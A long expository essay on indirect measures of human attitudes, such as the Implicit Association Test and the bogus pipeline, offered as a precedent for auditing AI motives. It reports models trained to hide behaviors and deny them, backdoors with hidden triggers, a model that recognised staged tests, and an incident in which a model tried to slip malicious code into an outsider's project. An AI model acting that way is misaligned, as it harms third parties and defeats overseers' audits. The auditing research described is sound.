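# Indirect measures of human attitudes as a precedent for auditing AI motives

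## What indirect measures are and how a test is judged

An indirect measure is a test that infers an attitude or a motive from what someone does, without asking them about it. An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something favorably or unfavorably, such as a liking for flowers or a distrust of banks. A motive is a goal or concern that steers behavior across situations, such as a wish for approval. Nobody can observe either, so psychologists have spent about a century building tests to infer them. In these tests, psychologists time people at sorting tasks, ask them what they see in inkblots, or leave them alone with a chance to cheat.

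The usual alternative to indirect measures is self-report, also called direct measurement, in which respondents mark a rating scale or pick the statement that fits. In *Implicit Measures of Attitudes*, Wittenbrink and Schwarz (2007) describe self-report as the dominant method throughout the social and behavioral sciences, and they discuss an old worry that respondents may be unwilling or unable to report their attitudes without bias.

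People who test AI models now have the same worry. A language model answers questions about itself fluently, and its developers want to know whether the answers match whatever steers its behavior. A model's "motive" here means whatever in it does that steering, and the word doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

### Respondents that will not tell and respondents that cannot

Self-report can fail because people are unwilling to give an accurate answer or because they are unable to. Project Implicit, which runs the best-known timed test online, illustrates both with smoking. One person who smokes two packs a day might report one out of embarrassment. Another might report one because she believes it or has never kept count.

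A chemical test can check what people say about whether they smoke. *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* (the country) compared people's answers with a urine test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Of the 445 people whose urine indicated smoking, 142 had said they did not smoke, made up of 100 of the 157 women and 42 of the 288 men. People generally know whether they smoke, and women should know it as well as men do, so concealment is a more likely explanation than ignorance, though a urine test can't show why people answered as they did.

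A chemical result doesn't always settle the question either. In *Comparison of CO breath testing and women's self-reporting of smoking behaviour*, a study of pregnant women in Scotland, 27 women who reported not smoking had at least 8 parts per million of carbon monoxide on their breath. One woman with a reading of 13 said her gas fire needed fixing. Another, with a reading of 24, said she had been sitting in front of a smoker on the bus. The researchers thought it almost certain that women with such readings were smokers who denied it, but they had to argue for that conclusion because an indirect score nearly always has some other possible cause.

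AI researchers can train a model to be a respondent that will not tell. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of an open language model to have hidden behaviors, 14 in all, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. At first, models that had learned a behavior from example conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned it from documents describing it confessed on about 51%. The researchers then trained the models against confessing. The more effective of their two methods reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively, while the behaviors themselves remained. This is a case of "will not" because the earlier confessions indicate that the models could use the information in their answers before training suppressed it. The 9% rate is better evidence of this than the 51% rate, since a model trained on documents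 may simply repeat them.

Even in people, it is harder to establish that someone cannot report an attitude than that they will not. Project Implicit extends its example of a smoker who keeps no count of her cigarettes to attitudes, saying that someone may sincerely believe that women and men are equally associated with science and still sort "men" and "science" together faster. Researchers dispute whether such a person is unaware of anything. *Pressured to be proud?*, a study of attitudes among members of minority groups, cites the psychologists Gawronski and Corneille for the view that no empirical evidence shows these tests capture attitudes people are unaware of. The smoker's ignorance is easier to establish, because someone else could count her cigarettes.

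For AI models, the nearest case is a self-description that does not match behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. He also collected 2,500 samples of the same models answering ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a subset of them. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers put it slightly below the average model in guardedness, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it about two standard deviations below average, and the raters placed it slightly above. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, also in 25 models, using scenarios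 written to match the questionnaire statements closely.

Contreras suggests that the training after a model's initial learning from text teaches the model to describe itself as a helpful and careful assistant, without tying that description to its behavior. If so, these models cannot report how cautious they are. But the mismatch between their reports and their behavior does not prove this alone, because a model that had learned to give flattering answers, and could give accurate ones under other conditions, would produce the same numbers.

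Some cases fit neither label. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. As the edits accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample observed with all 16 edits. Six of the seven models compared showed some gap of this kind between their answers and their actions. The models could answer correctly about harm when asked, but those answers did not predict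 what they would do.

If a respondent is concealing something, a test is useful only if the respondent can't easily control the result. If the respondent simply lacks the information, the test doesn't need to resist faking, and an observer who counts the cigarettes is enough.

### Four families of indirect test

Timed association tests infer a person's attitude from how fast they sort items into categories. *Implicit Association Test and Attitudes* (Kessel, Baker and Lewis) describes the original version, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998. People press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. Then the pairings switch, and flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Someone who sorts faster under the original pairing gets a score in favor of flowers.

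Projective tests use open-ended responses to ambiguous material. In one, the examiner shows a person an inkblot and asks what it might be. The examiner then draws conclusions about personality from what the person saw, which part of the blot they used, and how well its shape fits their answer. In others, the person tells a story about a picture.

With staged conduct, the tester arranges a situation and watches what happens. In a classic design for studying honesty, an experimenter collects pupils' test papers, secretly copies the answers, and returns the papers with a key so the pupils can mark their own. Any changed answer is evidence of cheating. The replays of the Mythos 5 attack are also a form of staged conduct.

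Employers give integrity questionnaires to job applicants to predict theft and other misconduct. For example, applicants might be asked whether they agree that most people would take something from work if they were sure of getting away with it. The scoring is based on the assumption that people who think theft is common or excusable are more likely to steal. Some of these questionnaires are only partly indirect, because they also include direct questions about past thefts.

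Psychologists often call the timed tests "implicit measures", which confuses the procedure with a theory about what it detects. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* puts this confusion first among the field's errors, and notes that indirect tests vary so much that it is doubtful they share any feature beyond being indirect. The term "indirect" describes the procedure without assuming what it detects.

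### What a correlation buys

Most evidence about tests comes as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two quantities rise together in an exact straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. The values in between are hard to interpret, and people tend to misread a correlation of .25 as "a quarter of the way to certainty".

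A better reading asks how often the test would put somebody on the correct side of the middle. Suppose that test scores and the thing they predict both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Predict that everyone above the median on the test is above the median on the outcome, and everyone below is below. The share of correct placements is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of .10 gives 53%, .25 gives 58%, and .50 gives 67%. Tossing a coin gives 50%.

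The formula comes from geometry. Let X and Y be the two quantities, each scaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is a normal variable unrelated to X. On a plot with X on one axis and Z on the other, people scatter equally in every direction around the center. The line where X changes sign and the line where Y changes sign cross at the center at an angle of arccos(r). The wrongly placed people lie in the two wedges of that angle, so their share is arccos(r)/π. Subtracting that from 1 gives the expression above.

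Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived an equation for the probability that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who scores higher on X also scores higher on Y. This equals the probability that someone above average on X is also above average on Y. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching handout, uses the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at .40. If a father is taller than average, there is a 63% chance that his son is too.

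The reading holds only for a split at the median. To find a motive that one model in a hundred has, a tester needs a different calculation, which depends on the base rate (how common the motive is among the models tested).

### The terms, applied to one questionnaire

Contreras's questionnaire illustrates the rest of the vocabulary, because he checked it in most of the ways psychologists check a test. It is a direct measure, but the same standards apply to indirect ones. Statistical analysis of the answers produced five scales, including guardedness, verbosity and responsiveness.

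A test's construct is the unobserved thing it is meant to measure. For the guardedness scale, the construct is a model's general caution, including its readiness to refuse ambiguous requests. The criterion is the behavior or fact outside the test that the score should predict. For this scale, it is how cautious human raters found the model's answers to ordinary requests, on average.

A measure's reliability is how consistent its results are. The 16 guardedness items agree closely, with an alpha of .94 (alpha is a standard index of agreement among items, with a maximum of 1), and scores barely changed from one set of runs to another. The criteria a measure is judged against are usually less reliable. When Contreras split each model's human ratings into random halves and compared them, the estimated reliability was .62 for guardedness and .31 for verbosity. Unreliability limits the correlation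 between two measures, which cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, that limit is about .78.

Convergent validity is how closely different measures of the same construct agree. Contreras wrote some items as plain statements for the model to rate and others as short scenarios with four options, both meant to measure the same tendencies. If both did, they should have ranked the 25 models in much the same order, but the average correlation between the two formats was −.07.

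Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a criterion. Many methodologists reserve the term for future outcomes, as *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* does, and say "concurrent" when both measurements happen at about the same time, but the logic is the same. The guardedness scale correlated −.14 with the human ratings, which is far below its ceiling and, with only 25 models, indistinguishable from zero. Verbosity had the highest correlation at .40, equivalent to 63% correct placements, but that estimate is also too uncertain to exclude zero. The average over the five scales was .09, so the questionnaire did about as well as chance despite its excellent reliability.

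Conversely, a score may count as predicting a criterion even when nobody has a theory of why it should, according to *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for test developers. That might be enough for an employer, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know a respondent's motive, because the score may predict the behavior for a reason unrelated to the motive.

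Incremental validity is how much a score adds to a prediction already made from another measure, usually self-report. Suppose an auditor has the verbosity questionnaire, which correlates .40 with the ratings, and adds an indirect test that also correlates .40 with them. The best combination of the two correlates .57 with the ratings if the tests are unrelated to each other, but only .42 if they correlate .80 with each other, because the new test then largely duplicates the questionnaire. The new test's own correlation with the ratings is .40 in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the test adds.

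Method variance is the part of the variation in scores that comes from the testing procedure rather than the construct. Contreras also had three language models rate the behavior samples. Their verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human raters, so AI judges' ratings of padding largely reflect length. On the responsiveness scale, which concerns how far a model adapts and engages, models' descriptions of themselves correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ones, although the judges and the humans agreed with each other at .59. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link between the self-descriptions and the AI judges' ratings. AI respondents and AI judges may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single comparison across 25 models that just reaches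 statistical significance. Still, a developer who had checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it fairly good.

### Alignment audits

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether an AI model has undesired objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the idea to Marks and colleagues and describes it as a systematic inquiry into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden goals. The auditor may be a person or another AI model using a set of tools.

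Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well such an auditor performs. Their investigating agent could question a model at length and then submit up to ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful additional tool, an indirect measure, raised that to 58.0%. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as raw text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to deny the behavior.

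The researchers could calculate those percentages only because they had planted the behaviors and could check the guesses against them. They had ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was in the model. An auditor who examines a model before its release has none. Psychologists have faced the same problem, since a study of smoking can measure cotinine but no chemical indicates prejudice. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who set out how to think about such cases, warned of the "infinite frustration" of checking every criterion against some more ultimate standard. They argued that when no criterion is entirely adequate, the tester has to investigate construct validity, which is whether the construct accounts for performance on the test.

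Each criterion an auditor might use has a defect of this kind. The model's own account is itself in doubt, and ratings by other models may share its biases. Behavior in a staged situation may mislead because the model may recognize that the situation is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust what its behavior meant.

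## Asking directly first, and finding out why the answer fails

Asking directly takes little effort, so a tester needs a reason to use a more elaborate method. The reason direct answers fail also affects what to try next, since pressure to be honest may work on respondents who withhold an answer but not on those who don't know it.

### The bogus pipeline

In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) proposed a way to deal with people's unwillingness to answer truthfully. They assumed that nobody wants a machine to prove them wrong about their own feelings. The experimenter convinces people that a machine can read their attitudes from their muscles or skin, then asks them to guess what it will read. The machine measures nothing, and the experimenter uses the guesses as data.

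The best demonstration came from Sigall and a colleague, Page, who studied the stereotypes held by 60 white American men. Each man filled in a short, harmless questionnaire, and an accomplice secretly copied his answers. The experimenter then taped electrodes to the forearms of half the men and told them that a machine could detect their first slight impulse to turn a wheel toward "agree" or "disagree". As the experimenter read out the questionnaire, the accomplice moved the machine's needle from the next room to match the copied answers. The experimenter also invited each man to try to fool the machine on one item. Finally, the experimenter hid the meter, read out 22 traits, and asked the man to predict how the machine would show him rating each one as a description of "Americans" or of "Negroes", the study's term for Black people. The other half of the men rated the traits without the machine.

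These are the average answers for two traits, on a scale from −3 (uncharacteristic) to 3 (characteristic):

| Trait and group | Ordinary rating | Guess at the machine's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, "Americans" | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Honest, "Negroes" | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Lazy, "Americans" | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Lazy, "Negroes" | −0.73 | 0.60 |

Each average comes from only 15 men, so the individual figures are rough. The pattern is more convincing, because the machine made the men harsher about one group and kinder about the other. In an earlier experiment, women who had just watched a man being rude on the telephone said they disliked him when attached to the machine and liked him when not. That result alone could mean that the machine makes people harsher about everybody, but the men rated "Americans" more favorably when attached to it, which is evidence against this.

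Jones and Sigall thought the machine might have made people tell the truth, but they offered two other explanations. People with mixed feelings may have overstated their prejudice, because it is less embarrassing to admit to bigotry and turn out fairly tolerant than to claim tolerance and turn out bigoted. Or people may have reported gut feelings when asked what their nerves were doing and considered opinions when asked an ordinary question, in which case both answers were honest. Jones and Sigall also pointed out that nobody had compared the machine with taking people aside and asking them to be completely candid, which might have worked just as well.

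So the bogus pipeline can show that a respondent has a second answer available, but not which answer reflects their attitude. Later evidence does support the idea that direct questions fail partly because people are unwilling to reveal their attitudes. *Biased by our imaginings*, a philosophical paper on implicit bias, describes a study by Jason Nier in which scores on a racism questionnaire were related to scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) when people believed that researchers could assess their true attitudes. Gawronski (2019), a review of the field, cites several studies in which direct and indirect measures agreed better among people who had little motivation to control prejudiced reactions.

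### What people cannot report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence for ignorance. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by drawing on common ideas about what causes such behavior, without observing the cause in themselves.

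The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred, but not why. Gawronski separates three things that a person might be unaware of: the attitude itself, where it came from, and how it affects their judgments and behavior. He accepts that people can be unaware of an attitude's origin, but notes that this is equally true of attitudes they report freely. He finds only weak evidence that people are unaware of an attitude's effects, and none that they are unaware of the attitude itself.

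His main support is a set of studies by Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014), who asked people to predict their scores on five IATs before taking them. The tests compared Black people, Asian people, Latino people, celebrities and children with other groups. The median correlation between a participant's five predictions and five scores was around .65. It was high whether or not people had taken an IAT before, and whether the researchers described the test as a measure of "true beliefs" or of "cultural associations". Participants' ordinary ratings of the groups showed the usual low correlations with their scores.

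A correlation of this kind shows that people know the pattern of their scores, but not that they know the size. Someone who predicts every score at half its true value still gets a correlation of 1. Goedderz (2023) notes that the people who predicted the pattern accurately also underestimated and mislabeled their results. This may explain why feedback on the Project Implicit website often surprises visitors. Gawronski attributes the surprise to the labels, since a person's idea of a "slight" preference need not match the website's, and neither is objectively correct.

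The basic result has held up well. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications and found a corrected average correlation of .56, with .61 in laboratories and .37 online. The original author ran or closely supervised all of the replications, so they are less independent than 17 replications would usually be. People can also predict their scores on topics less sensitive than race. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a median correlation of .59 for baked goods.

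### Whether the predictions come from introspection

Someone could make fairly accurate predictions without looking inward, by knowing that most people favor certain groups and predicting that common pattern. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* with five IATs on gender stereotypes. People's predictions for themselves were more accurate than either the typical pattern or the predictions of randomly chosen other participants, so shared knowledge explains only part of the accuracy.

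People might still be inferring their scores from facts about themselves. The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that we learn of these attitudes by observing our own behavior. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that participants made their predictions before taking the test, and nobody can observe behavior that hasn't happened yet. This isn't a strong objection, because past behavior is often a good guide. Someone who has noticed feeling tense around a group can predict a test result without any special access to the cause.

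A better way to separate inference from introspection is to give people a new attitude that they couldn't infer from what they already know. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) used unfamiliar targets and pushed people's timed responses and stated opinions in opposite directions, across four studies with 4,448 people. People either couldn't accurately predict their scores on the timed test, or could do so only if their two attitudes happened to agree. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* extends the work to eight experiments and 6,794 people. On average, people's predictions moved in the direction of their stated opinions, opposite to their test scores. The standardized relationship between predictions and scores was .35 for people whose two attitudes agreed and .06 for those whose attitudes conflicted.

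These results are hard to reconcile with direct access to the attitude, though an attitude created during an experiment may differ from one held for years. *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, a conference poster (Andreychik and Bayha, 2025), gives a small piece of evidence for direct access. People who had been shown a new image 30 times, too briefly to notice it, could predict their test reactions to it, while people who had never been shown it could not. This doesn't outweigh the larger experiments, since the study had 204 participants and there is only an abstract to go on.

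How respondents predict their hidden attitudes matters when choosing a test. Inferring them from stated attitudes works when the two match, but a tester has little need of an indirect measure then. When the two conflict, and an indirect measure would be most useful, respondents tend to repeat the stated attitude and sincerely give the wrong answer.

### The case for self-report

Corneille and Gawronski argue in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024) that most researchers who use implicit measures such as the IAT would do better to ask people directly. They reject six supposed advantages of implicit measures, which Kara-Yakoubian summarizes in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (2025).

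In the lecture slides *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?*, Toffalini disputes three supposed advantages of implicit measures over self-report. The first is that implicit measures are unaffected by people's wish to look good. In a study Toffalini quotes, taking the tests in public reduced anti-gay bias on an IAT by .40 standard deviations, compared with .17 and .35 on two questionnaires. The second is access to unconscious attitudes, which Toffalini rejects because people can predict their scores. The third is that only implicit measures capture automatic reactions, but a researcher can also do this by hurrying people's self-reports, or by asking people to ignore attractiveness when rating job candidates and measuring how much it still affects the ratings.

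They also dispute that implicit measures capture simple mental associations free of belief, since scores respond to whether a statement is true. The scores are not especially robust, and a single statement can change them. Some researchers average IAT scores over a region to measure prejudice in the whole society, but averaged questionnaire answers give very similar results, with correlations as high as .94.

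Corneille and Gawronski find that self-report is more reliable than indirect measures, generally predicts behavior better, and is more flexible. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask about a complicated policy proposal, while an IAT requires two opposing categories. Toffalini cites internal consistency (alpha) of .70 to .90 for the IAT and one other task, but around .50 for most other indirect tasks. When people retake even the two better tasks, their scores correlate only about .50 with their earlier ones, compared with about .75 for matching questionnaires.

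The psychologist David Moreau objected in 2025 that a measure needs to be stable over time only if the thing it measures is stable. A thermometer isn't broken because its reading changes with the weather. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, agreed, but said that they had been discussing studies that use a score to predict something later, where stability does matter. Moreau also suggested that implicit measures might detect small changes in a person's state that questionnaires miss, and that researchers could combine the two to separate lasting traits from passing states. Corneille and Gawronski replied that validated questionnaires for states already exist, that they knew of no evidence that implicit measures do better, and that comparing two such different tasks would confuse a change of state with a change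 of method.

Suppose an IAT has a reliability of .80 within one sitting, and scores from sittings a month apart correlate .50. Dividing .50 by .80 gives about .63, an estimate of how closely the two sets of scores would agree without measurement error within each sitting. Because this is below 1, something other than that error has changed, as Moreau's argument requires, but it could be the attitude or merely the circumstances of testing. A score that shifts with the occasion is of little use to someone looking for a motive.

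Despite all this, there is still a narrow case for indirect measures. Self-report's better record comes partly from subjects such as diet and safety, where people may have little to hide. Toffalini also notes that researchers learn about condom use by asking, so in that case one self-report is predicting another. The best evidence for indirect tests comes from experiments by Kurdi and colleagues, in which timed tests registered attitudes that people could not predict. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht criticizes the tests harshly but repeats Gawronski's caution that people may well act on biases they don't notice, even if an IAT is a poor way to find them.

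### Language models' answers and their behavior

Researchers have found it easier to give language models personality questionnaires than to show that the answers mean anything. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two standard human questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-regulation. They then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology. In one, a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, risking a penalty. In another, the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing it again with a user's contrary opinion.

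Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from human research, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did better, at 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. Telling models to adopt a personality changed their answers much more than their behavior. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as far more agreeable but were not consistently more willing to give way to a user.

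The study is a harsher test of self-report than it may appear. For the model-by-model results, the researchers checked whether a model's answers and behavior varied together across prompts, random settings and repeated runs. A model that described itself correctly and consistently would show little variation, and training had made most of the answers more consistent. The human benchmark is also questionable, since agreeableness might predict a model's behavior in a different direction from a person's. But Contreras avoided both problems by comparing different models with one another and writing questions about what language models do. His questionnaire still barely predicted human ratings. His models were also newer, since Han and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, none of them reasoning models.

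Models do better with some other questions. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behavior, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing it. The models could then describe the behavior, and one trained on insecure code wrote that its code was insecure. They had more trouble with backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor but by default could not state the trigger.

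*Looking Inward* (2024) adds a comparison like the one Rahmani Azad and colleagues made with people. The researchers trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and these models did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too. This is good evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outsider lacks. But these models had been trained to predict themselves, and the result doesn't show that a model will use such information when answering a questionnaire about whether it is cautious.

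### How to ask well

Asking a model to predict what it would do in a particular situation gives an auditor something more definite to check than asking "Are you honest?" Hahn's participants' predictions matched their test scores much more closely than their general ratings of the groups did, and Gawronski notes that direct and indirect measures agree more closely when they cover the same content. An auditor could describe a task to a model, ask what it would do if it found that the tests were broken, and then run the task.

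The order of the questions matters as well. Across six studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that people were more willing to acknowledge bias after predicting their reactions to pictures of minority groups. Some may just have inferred that they ought to admit bias. But their stated preferences also came closer to their IAT scores, which suggests that making the predictions made at least some answers more accurate.

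To look for concealment, the auditor can repeat a question while changing one thing about it. One version might only ask for candor, which is the comparison Jones and Sigall lacked, and another might mention that the auditor will check the answer against the model's behavior. The auditor should ask each version enough times to see how much the answers vary by chance, and should also ask about faults that the model is known not to have. If the model admits to those too, the new wording is leading it to confess whether or not it has the fault.

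To test whether a model's answers fail because it lacks self-knowledge, the auditor can ask it to predict its own behavior and ask a second model, given the same background information, to predict that behavior too. If the second model is just as accurate, the first model's account of itself adds nothing, and the auditor can observe its behavior instead. If the first model is more accurate, its answers are useful, at least on subjects where it has no reason to mislead.

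A consistent denial is the hardest answer to interpret. An innocent model would give one, but so would a model that doesn't know its own tendencies or one trained not to confess. Asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish these cases.

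## Association tests: how the IAT is scored and what its AI versions measure

The standard IAT has seven blocks of trials. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) illustrates them with the American presidential candidates of 2000. Words and pictures appear one at a time, and the person presses the left or right key for each.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
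|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Pleasant words or Bush | Unpleasant words or Gore |
| 4 | 40 | Pleasant words or Bush | Unpleasant words or Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 | 20 | Pleasant words or Gore | Unpleasant words or Bush |
| 7 | 40 | Pleasant words or Gore | Unpleasant words or Bush |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 only teach participants which key to press for each category. The score comes from the other four blocks. Half of the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order.

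### Computing D

Suppose someone's response times average 700 milliseconds when pleasant words share a key with Bush and 850 when they share one with Gore. If the standard deviation of all her response times is 300 milliseconds, her score, called D, is (850 − 700)/300 = 0.50 in Bush's favor.

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for general slowness. Someone who takes 1.5 times as long on every response would average 1,050 and 1,275 milliseconds, a gap of 225 instead of 150. But the standard deviation would also be 1.5 times as large, at 450, so D would still be 0.50.

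D can range from −2 to 2. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, count scores within 0.15 of zero as little or no bias. D cannot exceed 2 in either direction because the standard deviation is calculated across both pairings and so includes the gap between them. If the gap is g and times vary by s within each pairing, the overall standard deviation is √(s² + g²/4). When s is zero, this equals g/2, so D, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 2.

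In the full procedure, the scorer also discards responses slower than 10 seconds and excludes anyone who responds in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since such people often press keys at random. The scorer replaces the time for each wrong answer with the person's average time for correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds. The scorer then computes D once from blocks 3 and 6 and once from blocks 4 and 7, and averages the two. The two values count equally, although the second is based on twice as many responses, so someone with 0.60 on the first pair and 0.40 on the second scores 0.50.

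Greenwald and colleagues chose these rules by trying many alternatives on data from visitors to the test's website. One of their two main criteria was agreement with self-report, and the average correlation between IAT scores and self-report over four tests rose from .35 under the old rules to about .43. They argued that both measures partly reflect the strength of associations, so a better measure of associations should agree more with self-report, just as a more finely marked ruler would make measured height correlate more with weight. This criterion is reasonable for elections, where most people have little to hide, but it would be a poor way to tune a test for a respondent suspected of concealment, because it would favor whichever version best reproduced the respondent's public answers.

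The other main criterion was that slow people shouldn't get more extreme scores merely for being slow, and the new rules did much better on this. One version of the old rules had the highest internal consistency of all, but Greenwald and colleagues suspected this was partly because it consistently measured people's slowness.

### Priming and misattribution

In evaluative priming, a person briefly sees a word or picture, such as a face, and then sorts a second word as good or bad. If she sorts good words faster after one kind of face than after another, the tester infers that she has a more favorable attitude toward the first kind. Morehouse and Banaji describe a forerunner of this method by Dovidio, Evans and Tyler, who showed people the label "Black" or "White" and then a trait, and asked whether the trait could ever be true of that group. People answered faster when positive traits followed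 "White" and negative traits followed "Black".

*An inkblot for attitudes* (2005) presents the affect misattribution procedure, which measures attitudes from people's judgments instead of their response times. People briefly see a picture, then an unfamiliar symbol such as a Chinese character, and say whether the symbol is pleasant. They are told to ignore the picture, but their reaction to it tends to carry over to the symbol. Warning people about this did not affect the results, and the scores were strongly related to stated political attitudes and voting intentions. But a tester can't assume that this procedure, priming and the IAT would rank people in the same order.

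### What else affects an IAT score

Some people are better at the sorting task than others. Elder et al. (2023) tried to separate this skill from attitudes in 2,036 people who took the race IAT twice. In one of their models, an association such as "White" with "good" may come to mind, and the person may also identify the correct key. If neither happens, the person guesses. If both happen and they conflict, the person may or may not overcome the association. The researchers estimated the probability of each process from people's right and wrong answers.

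Detection of the correct key, which reflects how accurately a person sorted, was the most stable process, with a correlation of .52 between the two occasions. The correlation was .32 for associating White with good and only .10 for associating Black with bad. The associations were less stable partly because they were harder to estimate. These figures do not show how much each process contributes to a D score, because the model uses errors while D depends mostly on response times.

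Greenwald and colleagues note that whichever pairing comes first tends to look stronger, because practicing it interferes with the second. Extra practice trials between the two reduce this effect. People who have taken an IAT before also get less extreme scores, so a tester can't directly compare a person's first and second scores.

An IAT score could reflect unfamiliarity with one group's names rather than dislike of the group. Unfamiliar names and unpleasant words may both stand out, and sorting is easier when everything that stands out shares a key.

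People may also know an association without agreeing with it. Morehouse and Banaji report that among 3.3 million Americans who took the race IAT online between 2007 and 2020, 65% associated good more strongly with White than with Black, but only 29% said they preferred White people. These figures might reflect hidden dislike or what people have repeatedly seen and heard. Greenwald and colleagues themselves distinguish an automatic preference from prejudice in the ordinary sense of endorsing negative attitudes, and their website told visitors that many people with an automatic preference aren't prejudiced in that sense.

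A clearer example comes from work by Hauser and Schwarz on words that people rate as neutral, cited by Apsel and Jones (2026) in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. Indirect tests find a negative association for "cause", which often appears near words such as "damage", and a positive one for "restore", which often appears near words such as "peace". Few people are likely to dislike the word "cause" itself, so ordinary exposure to language is enough to produce this kind of result.

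### Persons or situations

Individual scores on the race IAT change a good deal within days or weeks, while averages for whole places are much steadier. To explain this, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) that a score reflects which ideas come easily to mind at the time, which depends heavily on a person's surroundings. If so, the scores describe environments better than they describe people.

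When students at 18 campuses took the test twice, their two scores correlated .25 for individuals and .72 for campus averages. Averaging alone did not create this stability, because the correlation between averages fell to about the individual level when the researchers shuffled students into imaginary campuses. History also seems to matter. *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, a set of National Academies slides by Payne, reports that average bias correlates with the proportion of the population enslaved in 1860, at .37 across counties and .64 across states.

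Connor and Evers replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the tests measure it with substantial error. Averaging cancels much of that error, and average scores for places will be stable if people with more bias are even slightly concentrated in some of them. To show where the opposing argument could lead, they averaged scores by day of the week. Scores were highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the daily averages had a retest correlation of .95. The day of the week explained only about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's own earlier score.

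Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, agreed that scores vary between people as well as between places, and that they vary more between people. They had meant that the differences between places are more systematic.

Some arithmetic shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each campus tests 100 students. The campus accounts for 1.7% of the variation in scores, lasting differences among students on the same campus account for 23.3%, and the other 75% is noise. The correlation between an individual's two scores is then .017 + .233 = .25. In the campus averages, student differences and noise shrink a hundredfold, so the correlation is

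(.017 + .00233)/(.017 + .00983) = .72

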